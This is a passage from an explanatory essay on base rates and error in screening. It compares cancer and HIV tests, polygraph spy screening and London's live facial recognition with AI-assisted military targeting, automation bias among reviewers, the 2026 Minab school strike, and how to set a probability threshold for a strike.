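Low error rates are only part of the case for screening. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), written for WHO, sets out ten principles that health services still use. The disease should be an important problem with an accepted treatment and a recognisable early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops. The test should be suitable and acceptable to the public. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available, because a screening test only identifies people who need a proper diagnosis. Doctors should agree on whom to treat, the cost should be reasonable, and case-finding should continue over time.

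Later criteria call for more evidence. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British governments, asks for high-quality randomised trials showing that a programme reduces deaths or illness. It also asks that the benefit to the people screened outweigh the harms, including false positives, overdiagnosis and overtreatment. A test with excellent precision can still fail these criteria if earlier treatment does not help.

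HIV testing easily meets these criteria, because treatment works and a third test removes most remaining errors at little cost. Galleri has not met them yet. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* points out that deaths are the established measure of a cancer screening trial. NHS-Galleri will first compare deaths three years after the participants' last visits, and even then it may be too small to settle whether Galleri reduces them.

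### How far the comparison with targeting holds

The same arithmetic applies to targeting, but the safeguards transfer poorly, and confirmation is the clearest example. Doctors can follow a blood test with a biopsy, which gives them a different kind of evidence, and they wait weeks for it if necessary. Armies also vet candidates, and they can sometimes add a human source or prolonged observation. But an analyst who rereads the phone records that produced a flag is doing something closer to repeating the blood test. There may be no equivalent of a biopsy for membership of an armed group, short of detaining and questioning the person.

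The people screened have also agreed to it. NHS-Galleri's organisers invited almost 1.5 million people, and about 143,000 gave written consent. They accepted the risk of a false alarm because they hoped to benefit, and a patient who doubts a result can ask for another test. Nobody expects an army to obtain consent from its enemies, but the delivery driver in the invented district has not agreed to be flagged either, gains nothing from it, and has no chance to explain why the route passed a member's house.

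Most of the figures above depend on recorded outcomes. England's cancer registry covers people whom the test cleared as well as those it flagged, so Neal and colleagues could estimate sensitivity, which was not possible from the check on Lavender's list. The registry does not record cancers that return, so 17 people in the first round whose earlier cancer had come back counted as false positives. The researchers could correct this because the patients and their records were still there to examine. A strike destroys much of the evidence about whether it was justified, and nobody can follow up two years later to learn whether the person killed would have turned out to be a fighter.

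Targeting also differs from screening because fighters change their habits to avoid detection, so a likelihood ratio measured last year, however carefully, may no longer apply. Tumours don't change their behaviour in response to a published threshold. Some cancers are hard to find, but researchers can measure this and expect it to stay roughly stable. Over the three rounds, Galleri caught 89 percent of liver and bile duct cancers but only 2.5 percent of melanomas.

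Overdiagnosis has a counterpart in targeting. Software may correctly identify someone as a junior member of an armed group who would never have taken part in an attack, or whom the group replaces within a week. That strike counts as a success when precision is measured, and further checks of the person's membership would confirm the label. To find out whether such strikes reduce violence, an army would have to compare levels of violence with and without them, as screening trials compare deaths with and without screening.

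## What security screening shows about rare offenders

Spies and fugitives, like fighters, try to avoid detection, and a security agency may never learn which of the people it cleared were guilty. Some searches for rare offenders still work far better than others.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used polygraphs to screen employees for espionage. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the science behind this practice.

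Its central example has the same base rate as the invented district, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. The test in the example has an "accuracy index" of 0.90, so a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90 percent of the time. The council thought real polygraphs could not be this accurate. The first four rows of the table are the council's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

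| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare innocent employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |

The stricter threshold raises the likelihood ratio of a failed test from 5 to about 51. But 39 of the 41 people who fail are still innocent, and eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access to secrets. The agency could still truthfully report that the test is right 99.5 percent of the time.

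The evidence for polygraph accuracy came from 57 studies of specific incidents, most of them mock crimes. An experimenter who stages a theft knows who took the money, but an agency that asks whether someone has ever revealed classified information does not know the answer, and the employee may be unsure what counts. Studies of real investigations often lacked an independent way to establish who had lied. The council therefore refused to apply the measured accuracy to screening, where it expected accuracy to be lower.

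It also warned about evasion, since people can deliberately alter every response a polygraph measures. A foreign agent has both the motive and the resources to learn how, so tests on untrained volunteers may greatly overstate how sensitive the polygraph is for the people the agency most wants to catch. Truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups or are already suspected may show the same responses as liars.

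Doctors can follow a weak screening test with a better one, but the council found no better test to follow the polygraph. It advised agencies that kept using polygraphs to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. It accepted that polygraphs might deter spies and prompt confessions because people believe they work, but the same belief could lead agencies to relax other precautions. Congress told the Department of Energy to revise its programme in light of the report. Six years after the report, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed ending polygraph screening as one option.

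### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) also searches large crowds for a few people, but almost all of its alerts are correct. Its facial recognition system compares the face of everyone who walks past its cameras with a watchlist of photographs. If a face's similarity to a photograph exceeds a threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

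*LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) summarises the Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition for September 2024 to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. Precision was 99.5 percent, and the false positive rate was about 1 in 300,000. Police arrested 962 people.

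Targets were no more common among the faces the Met scanned than in the invented district. About one face in 1,450 led to a correct alert, while one in 1,000 adults in the district was a member. But the district's software wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-targets, about 3,000 times the Met's rate.

Later figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers nearly 300 deployments up to 16 October, which scanned about 4.65 million faces. They produced 2,878 alerts, 17 of them confirmed as false, and 1,496 arrests. The Met classed about 50 other alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, precision would be 97.7 percent.

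### Why so few of the alerts are false

The Met sets its facial recognition threshold high, at 0.64 throughout 2026. Mansfield (2023) tested the Met's NEC software in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The tests implied about one false alert per 6,000 faces at a threshold of 0.60 and produced none at 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*.

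The next table applies three false positive rates to three million faces. It uses 2,067 correct alerts for all three rates, although a lower threshold would probably produce more.

| False positive rate | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, the limit suggested in British police guidance | 3,000 | 41% |
| 1 in 6,000, as tested at 0.60 | 500 | 81% |
| 1 in 300,000, as observed on the street | 10 | 99.5% |

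A force could satisfy the guidance and still have more false alerts than correct ones.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, since every extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to resemble somebody on it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which covers a different company's software, gives a false positive rate of 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 photographs, about the size of the Met's list, and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. Sensitivity was 89 percent in both cases. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the test with 180,000 photographs and scaled the results down, using the rule that a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. Both rates are rough because only three volunteers triggered a false alert at that threshold.

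By the same rule, if the Met extended its list from 18,000 photographs to nine million, roughly the population of London, its false positive rate would rise from 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 600.

The software also has an unusually clear task, which is to determine whether a passer-by is the person in the photograph, so testers can know the correct answers in advance. For the laboratory's test, 401 actors and police cadets walked past cameras in real London crowds, with barcodes that recorded each pass. Polygraph screening for spies can't be tested this way because nobody can recruit that many known spies.

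Finally, an officer can compare the two faces and ask for a name. Jacques reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. These checks limit the harm from false alerts, but they do not explain why there were only ten, because the Met counts a false alert even if the officer ignores it.

The record contains much less evidence of how many wanted people the Met misses. The Met announces deployments in advance and puts up signs, so a fugitive can take another street. This evasion makes the cameras less useful but barely affects precision, since people who stay away cannot cause false alerts.

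### Two searches with the same error rate

More than 470,000 people passed live facial recognition cameras during a pilot in Croydon, south London, and there was one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests.

The British Transport Police ran its own trial at London railway stations. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the trial scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000 and also had one false match. It led to no arrests. According to EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*, the force said this was because it was looking only for serious offenders.

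Croydon and the rail trial had almost identical false positive rates. In Croydon, precision was above 99 percent even counting only the alerts that led to arrests as correct. If the rail trial's only alert was the one false match, its precision was zero. A military search for a few senior commanders is more like the rail trial, so a record like Croydon's would be a poor guide to how often the search's alerts would be right.

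### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

Even when the average error rate is low, the rate for one group can be much higher. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

That depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. If half were Black and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5 percent of the time. If a quarter were Black, the chance would be about 1 in 2,400. The Met puts its cameras in areas with more crime, whose residents may differ from Londoners as a whole, so the city's average is not the right comparison. A watchlist with many photographs of Black men could also cause the imbalance, because Black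 passers-by would resemble more of the people on it, but the errors would be no fairer for that reason.

Tests show the threshold affects the size of the racial gap in wrong matches. The Met's software wrongly matched Black people more often than others at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. Mansfield told a parliamentary committee that police did not appear to use such low settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

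The gap was far wider in software that police used for a different task, searching stored custody photographs for a face from a crime scene. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this software. At a low threshold, according to the AI Incident Database, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people, 5.5 percent for Black people and 9.9 percent for Black women. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says has no statistically significant bias.

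Differences this large change how likely a match is to be right. Suppose one in ten of the people police search for is in the database, and the tool finds 90 percent of those who are. A match would be right 99.6 percent of the time for a white person, but only about half the time for a Black woman. An army that tests software on one population and uses it on another could trust its matches too much without noticing, since everyone in the new area might belong to the group with the high error rate.

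### Recognising a person and inferring what they intend

In a programme called SPOT, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained airport officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and to refer suspicious ones for extra screening. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2010 that about two billion passengers had used the airports involved between 2004 and 2008. Officers referred about 152,000 of them, and police arrested about 1,100, or 0.7 percent of those referred. Many of the arrests were for immigration offences, outstanding warrants or forged documents, so the 0.7 percent overstates how often officers found what they were looking for.

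GAO also found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had travelled through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. These cases do not establish the programme's sensitivity, because some of the travellers may have had nothing planned that day and no reason to look nervous, and other plotters may remain unknown.

In a second review in 2013, GAO concluded from decades of research that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. It recommended that the TSA limit funding for the programme. If a screener suspects 54 percent of liars and 46 percent of truthful people, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so suspicion hardly changes the odds that a passenger is dangerous. A stricter threshold helps little when the evidence is that weak.

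Police can usually settle a doubtful face match with an identity document or a fingerprint, but no document proves that a passenger has no plans to attack an aircraft. People who look nervous may be afraid of flying. Similarly, SKYNET, the NSA's search for couriers, ranked a journalist's phone highest among those of certain travellers.

Facial recognition does not avoid this problem entirely, because somebody has to decide who belongs on the watchlist. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders after alerts. All 30 matches could have been correct, but officers found that only three people had breached their conditions. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* objects that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. In the annual figures, fewer than half of the alerts led to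 an arrest, which fits that objection but is also consistent with 99.5 percent of the matches being correct.

An army looking for a named commander also has to establish whether its cameras have matched the right face and whether that person belongs on its list. Israeli officers reportedly estimated that 90 percent of the people on Lavender's list belonged there. With a list that accurate, about one in ten strikes would be aimed at the wrong person even if the cameras recognised faces correctly 99.5 percent of the time. The army's cameras would probably do worse than the Met's. Sensitivity in the laboratory's tests ranged from 84 to 93 percent between places and dates, even though it filmed its volunteers on bright, sunny days.

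### When police stop or arrest the wrong person

According to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, the Met's facial recognition system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Londoner, in 2024, and officers held him for about 30 minutes even though he showed them identity documents. The officers had immediate access to evidence that should have ended the stop, but they gave more weight to the alert. Thompson joined a legal challenge to the technology, and the Met won the case in 2026.

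The Met says that no false alert from its live cameras has led to an arrest. SC Media reports that campaigners cite a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Searches of stored photographs carry a greater risk of wrongful arrest, because the suspect is not standing in front of an officer and the database may be enormous. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after software matched a blurry security image to an old driving licence photograph, and they held him for about 30 hours.

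Both men were harmed, but they could show that the software was wrong, and the authorities could release them. Prosecutors dropped the case against Williams. In 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to settle a lawsuit and barred its police from arresting anyone based on a face match alone.

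## When a second check removes false positives

Detroit police now need a second piece of evidence before they can arrest anyone on a face match. Armed forces give a similar assurance about automated targeting. They say the software only proposes targets, and people check each one and catch the false positives before anyone fires. Pentagon officials have defended the Maven Smart System in much the same way, stressing that it does not select targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg.

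A second check removes false positives only if it does not repeat the software's mistakes. Reviewers must also keep their own judgement after seeing the software's answer, and keep noticing errors when errors are rare. When someone finds an error, word of it must reach a person who can stop the strike.

### Checks that make different mistakes

Suppose software flags 1,000 people and 100 of them are targets, so its precision is 10 percent. A second check passes 95 percent of the targets and 5 percent of the non-targets. That leaves 95 targets and 45 non-targets, which raises precision to 68 percent.

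Suppose the check relies on the same misleading data as the software and passes 80 percent of the non-targets. The approved list then contains the 95 targets and 720 non-targets, so precision is just under 12 percent. The check could still look thorough to an outsider, because the reviewers rejected 185 names, nearly a fifth of the original list, and 180 of those rejections were correct.

The two cases differ in whether the checks are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know a person's true status, an error by one check does not change the probability of an error by the other. The second check must be no more likely to misidentify a non-target whom the software wrongly flagged than to misidentify any other non-target. Good checks will still agree most of the time because both are usually right.

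Likelihood ratios multiply only under this condition. The formula that always holds is:

odds after both checks = odds before × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the second check *among flagged cases*

The last term is the share of flagged targets that pass, divided by the share of flagged non-targets that pass. It is 95 ÷ 5, or 19, in the first example and 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, in the other. If the checks are conditionally independent, testers can measure this ratio on anyone, flagged or not. Otherwise, measuring it on people who were not flagged can give a badly misleading result. A check that passes 5 percent of randomly chosen civilians may pass 80 percent of flagged civilians, because the software flagged them for looking like targets.

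In the invented district, an analyst who maps the delivery driver's phone locations will see the same visits that led the software to flag the driver, and may find them just as suspicious. If the analyst instead watches the house and sees the driver hand over a parcel, that evidence could still be wrong, but not for the same reasons as the software's flag.

A second check removes far fewer false positives if it shares even some of the first check's causes of error. In the table, some of the 900 wrong flags have a cause that also produces an error in the second check, so those non-targets always pass. The second check passes 5 percent of the other wrong flags.

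| Wrong flags whose cause also fools the second check | Non-targets that pass | Precision after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 68% |
| 10% | about 131 | 42% |
| 25% | about 259 | 27% |
| 50% | about 473 | 17% |
| 79% | about 720 | 12% |

Adding more checks does not remove errors that all the checks share. A third check of the same quality would raise precision from 68 to 98 percent if all the errors were independent, but only from 42 to 50 percent if a tenth of the wrong flags had a cause that made all three checks err. This is why WHO wants the tests in an HIV diagnosis to be distinct products.

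Checks can also fail on the same objects without sharing any data. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about 6 percent of objects. But Maven did far worse in bad weather or poor visibility, which presumably hamper people too, so both could fail on well over 6 percent, up to a maximum of 16 percent.

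### Reviewers who see the machine's answer

A reviewer with fresh evidence may still add little if the software's label sways how they read it, because their approval then partly repeats the label. Hawley blamed this automation bias for some of Patriot crews' mistakes, and several experiments have since measured it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which mark it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

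When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and in 67 percent in an online experiment with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 percent more confident in it, although the agreement was uninformative.

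Suppose reviewers as accurate as the laboratory group examined the list of 1,000 flags. Relying on their own judgement, they would raise precision from 10 to about 22 percent. If they gave way to the software in 58 percent of disagreements, regardless of who was right, precision would reach only about 12 percent. (The real participants gave way somewhat less often when they had been right, so this slightly overstates the loss.)

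Holbrook and colleagues made the task hard on purpose and write that it does not resemble real threat detection. The participants were not military analysts, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been correct. People who are unsure what they saw for half a second have some reason to welcome a second opinion. But the experiment was easier on them in one respect than a targeting cell would be, because they gave their own answer before they heard the robot's.

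Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to military work. About 9,000 adults in nine countries each identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random. They changed their answer in 23 percent of those rounds. With AI advice, the rate was about 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

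A little knowledge of AI may therefore increase reliance on it. But switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The participants had got barely half of their practice rounds right, about the same as guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group did so 18.2 percent of the time, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

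This is the best evidence here that military reviewers can resist bad advice, though it comes from student volunteers and the surveys were three years apart. The guide also matters because it let cadets compare a wing with a drawing of one, whereas no drawing shows what a member of an armed group looks like.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That much distrust would be a serious problem too, but the figure probably overstates it. The number of trials they analysed almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which participants were already right and had nothing to change.

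People do say they distrust military AI. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. However, people's stated reasons are weaker evidence than their behavior, and resolving a moral dilemma is a different task from identifying a vehicle.

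Sources disagree about even the most famous case, in which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the ship's combat system showed the airliner as a fighter and that the crew deferred to it despite contrary data. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified the airliner correctly and the crew overrode it. The two accounts differ on whether the crew trusted the system too much or too little.

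### Rare mistakes are easy to miss

A better classifier makes the remaining mistakes harder for a reviewer to catch, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. If 99 percent of a list is correct, only one name in a hundred is a mistake.

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss an object more often when it is rare. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, people missed the object 7 percent of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later work found the same weakness in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for objects that appeared in either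 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attributed most misses of the rarer objects to wandering attention.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which the object was common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms.

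Reviewers are more likely to miss whatever is rare on a list. When only 10 percent of the names are targets, a reviewer who rejects names out of habit will reject some targets. On a list like Lavender's, reportedly 90 percent correct, non-targets are rare, and a reviewer used to approving names will approve some of them too. If a list of 1,000 names contains only ten non-targets, a reviewer who misses 30 percent of them leaves three on the list. At the 7 percent miss rate, fewer than one would remain on average.

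These experiments used pictures, not intelligence files, so applying their results to target review is an inference. But research on automation supports it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Reviewers would presumably make more errors when reviews are as short as the 20 seconds reported for Lavender.

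### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, including more than 100 children under 12, according to UN and Iranian figures cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A UN mission later counted 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

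Satellite images show that the building was once part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The New York Times (2026) found that watchtowers near the building were gone, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were blue and pink.

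The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. By late October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

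Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still coded the building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. American officials later said that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. This account comes from 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the missed note similarly.

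The same officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are true, some staff were counting on a check that nobody was performing.

It is unclear what part AI played in choosing the school. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and quotes retired general David Petraeus as believing that a human made the final decision. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. These claims are compatible, since a person can approve a site that software recommends, and both can rely on the same bad record.

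The central problem seems to be that reviewers shared the same outdated information. Semafor notes that people who checked the target against that information had little cause to question it unless they also compared new satellite photographs with old ones. It is unclear whether anybody asked for that comparison. If every reviewer consulted the old record, each would have approved the site whether it was still a base or had become a school. The likelihood ratio of their approval would have been about 1, however many reviewers there were. The imagery and the 2019 note could have corrected them, but neither informed the decision.

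One strike cannot show how often review fails. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, puts the number of American strikes in Iran at 13,500, almost all of them supported by Maven. To estimate the failure rate, outsiders would also need to know how many wrong targets the reviewers removed. The errors that reviewers have to find may be rare among so many strikes. If one target record in a thousand were as outdated as the one in Minab, 13 or 14 of the 13,500 strikes would rely on such records.

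The Pentagon once had the beginnings of a more independent check. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that a programme launched in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Planners who start by locating civilians need the target file less, so they are less likely to repeat its mistakes. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. Nobody can test that now, but it is plausible, because a study cited by Crootof found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

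### AI as the second check

Some people conclude from Minab that the military should have used more AI. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the blogger benvanroo imagines a language model comparing a military record last updated in 2014 with satellite images from 2025, a news report of the school's opening and an aid group's enrolment figures. In this scenario, all three sources contradict the record, so the model sends the case back to a person. According to the post, the existing software could not be expected to catch the conflict, because a building's designation in Maven stays the same until someone changes it.

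Central Command has since moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World reports that the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened its review of planned targets. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an outdated entry can remain until a person fixes it. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection to a divided Washington.

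The independence of a second check depends mainly on its evidence. Software that compares a target file with the database the file came from will find a perfect match, even if the database entry is wrong. Current imagery and local records are better evidence, provided they do not derive from the old entry. If the check uses a model that learned what a military site looks like from old target files, the model may have learned their mistakes, even if it comes from another company.

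The model should also answer an open question about the building, such as what it is used for, before it is told that somebody has nominated the building. Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest making people deliberate before they receive the AI's recommendation. A contradiction must delay the strike until someone resolves it, or it may end up like the analyst's note from 2019.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 target records are outdated, and that a check of this kind raises an alarm for 80 percent of the outdated records and 2 percent of the others. Of its 278 alarms, 80 are correct. Most of the alarms are false because outdated records are rare, just as most flags are wrong when targets are rare, but after a false alarm here an analyst only has to look at a building again. The share of outdated records falls from 1 in 100 among all records to about 1 in 490 among those that raise no alarm.

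These rates are invented, and the blogger benvanroo says nobody has done the work needed to measure the real ones. He or she proposes running past target files with and without AI assistance and comparing the errors. The test files would have to include many outdated records, since a check that does well on correct records may still miss every outdated one. The comparison should also include human reviewers with the same imagery and enough time. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Pentagon replacing such people with software, which substitutes one check for another instead of adding a second.

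Buildings are also easier to check than people. A school leaves public traces, although an enemy who knows about the check could fake them. Most people have no public record showing that they do not belong to an armed group. For the delivery driver, the most useful independent evidence might be the employer's delivery schedule, if the army thought to ask for it.

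## Where to set the threshold for a strike

Independent checks can make it much more likely, but not certain, that a person on a target list is a target. Somebody has to decide what probability is high enough for a strike, a decision that depends on how much harm a wrong strike does compared with the good a right one does.

### Weighing a wrong strike against a right one

Let p be the probability that a person is a target, B the benefit of striking a real target, and L the harm of striking a non-target, both measured against not striking. A strike brings the benefit with probability p and the harm with probability 1 − p. On average, it does more good than harm only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

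strike only if p > L ÷ (L + B)

If a wrong strike does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the probability that the target is correctly identified has to exceed 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent, for a strike to do more good than harm on average.

*Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) derives the same rule for legal decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a nuclear power plant. A regulator may be right to refuse a licence even if the plant is probably safe, because a disaster would be so much worse than losing a safe plant's electricity. Likewise, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

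When a false alarm does little harm, even a remote chance can justify acting. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives the example of searching for something present in only one case in a million. If a find gains 1,000,000 and a false alarm loses 100, the searcher should act on any case with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance. A wrong strike does serious harm, so the threshold must be much higher. On the invented district's list, where 1 person in 12 is a member of the armed group, striking everyone would be justified only if killing a member did more than eleven times as much good as killing a non-member did harm.

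L and B need not be sums of money. Elkan notes that multiplying both by the same number doesn't change the decision, so only their ratio matters. But the planner has to measure both from the same starting point, and Elkan finds an error of this kind in a published dataset on German bank loans. A military planner could make a similar mistake by counting two lives as saved by a strike and the same two as lost by inaction, which doubles B. If L is nine times the true B, this mistake lowers the required probability from 90 to 82 percent.

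A strike can also kill bystanders, whether or not the person it was aimed at is a target. If the harm to them is C, it adds to the harm of a wrong strike and reduces the benefit of a right one, so the required probability becomes (L + C) ÷ (L + B). If L is nine times B and C is half of B, the required probability rises from 90 to 95 percent. If C is as large as B, even certainty about the target is not enough to justify a strike.

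L can also include harm beyond the people killed. Kaplow derives a different rule for decisions people anticipate, because the fear of a mistaken penalty discourages harmless as well as harmful behaviour. If reporters stop meeting militants and drivers stop delivering to certain streets for fear of being mistaken for fighters, that is part of the harm of wrong strikes.

### What a required probability implies

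If p is the lowest probability at which a commander will strike, the rule implies that the ratio of L to B is p ÷ (1 − p).

| Lowest probability at which the commander will strike | Harm of one wrong strike, counted in missed targets |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

A commander who accepts a threshold of 90 percent confidence treats one wrong strike as no worse than missing nine targets. Raising the threshold to 99 percent makes the implied harm of a wrong strike eleven times as large.

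These ratios apply to the least certain person on the list, not to the average. Lavender's list was reportedly 90 percent correct. If the people nearest the threshold on such a list have only a 60 percent chance of being targets, an army that strikes everyone on it is treating a wrong strike as at most 1.5 times as bad as missing a target.

Sometimes nobody has consciously chosen the ratio between the harm of a wrongful strike and the harm of a missed target. Elkan explains that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which means labelling a case a target whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be one. An army that uses such software without adjusting it has accepted a ratio of 1, which treats the two errors as equally harmful.

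A strike threshold can reflect how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target, but it does not by itself determine how often each error occurs. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer", and many lawyers have concluded that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91 percent certain (10 ÷ 11). *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that this does not follow, because a 91 percent standard can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty. For the same reason, a commander who requires 90 percent certainty will not necessarily miss nine targets for every wrong strike.

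The required probability does not depend on how rare targets are, but the evidence needed to reach it does. In Kaplow's version of the rule, the likelihood ratio of all the evidence has to exceed:

(odds against being a target before the evidence) × (L ÷ B)

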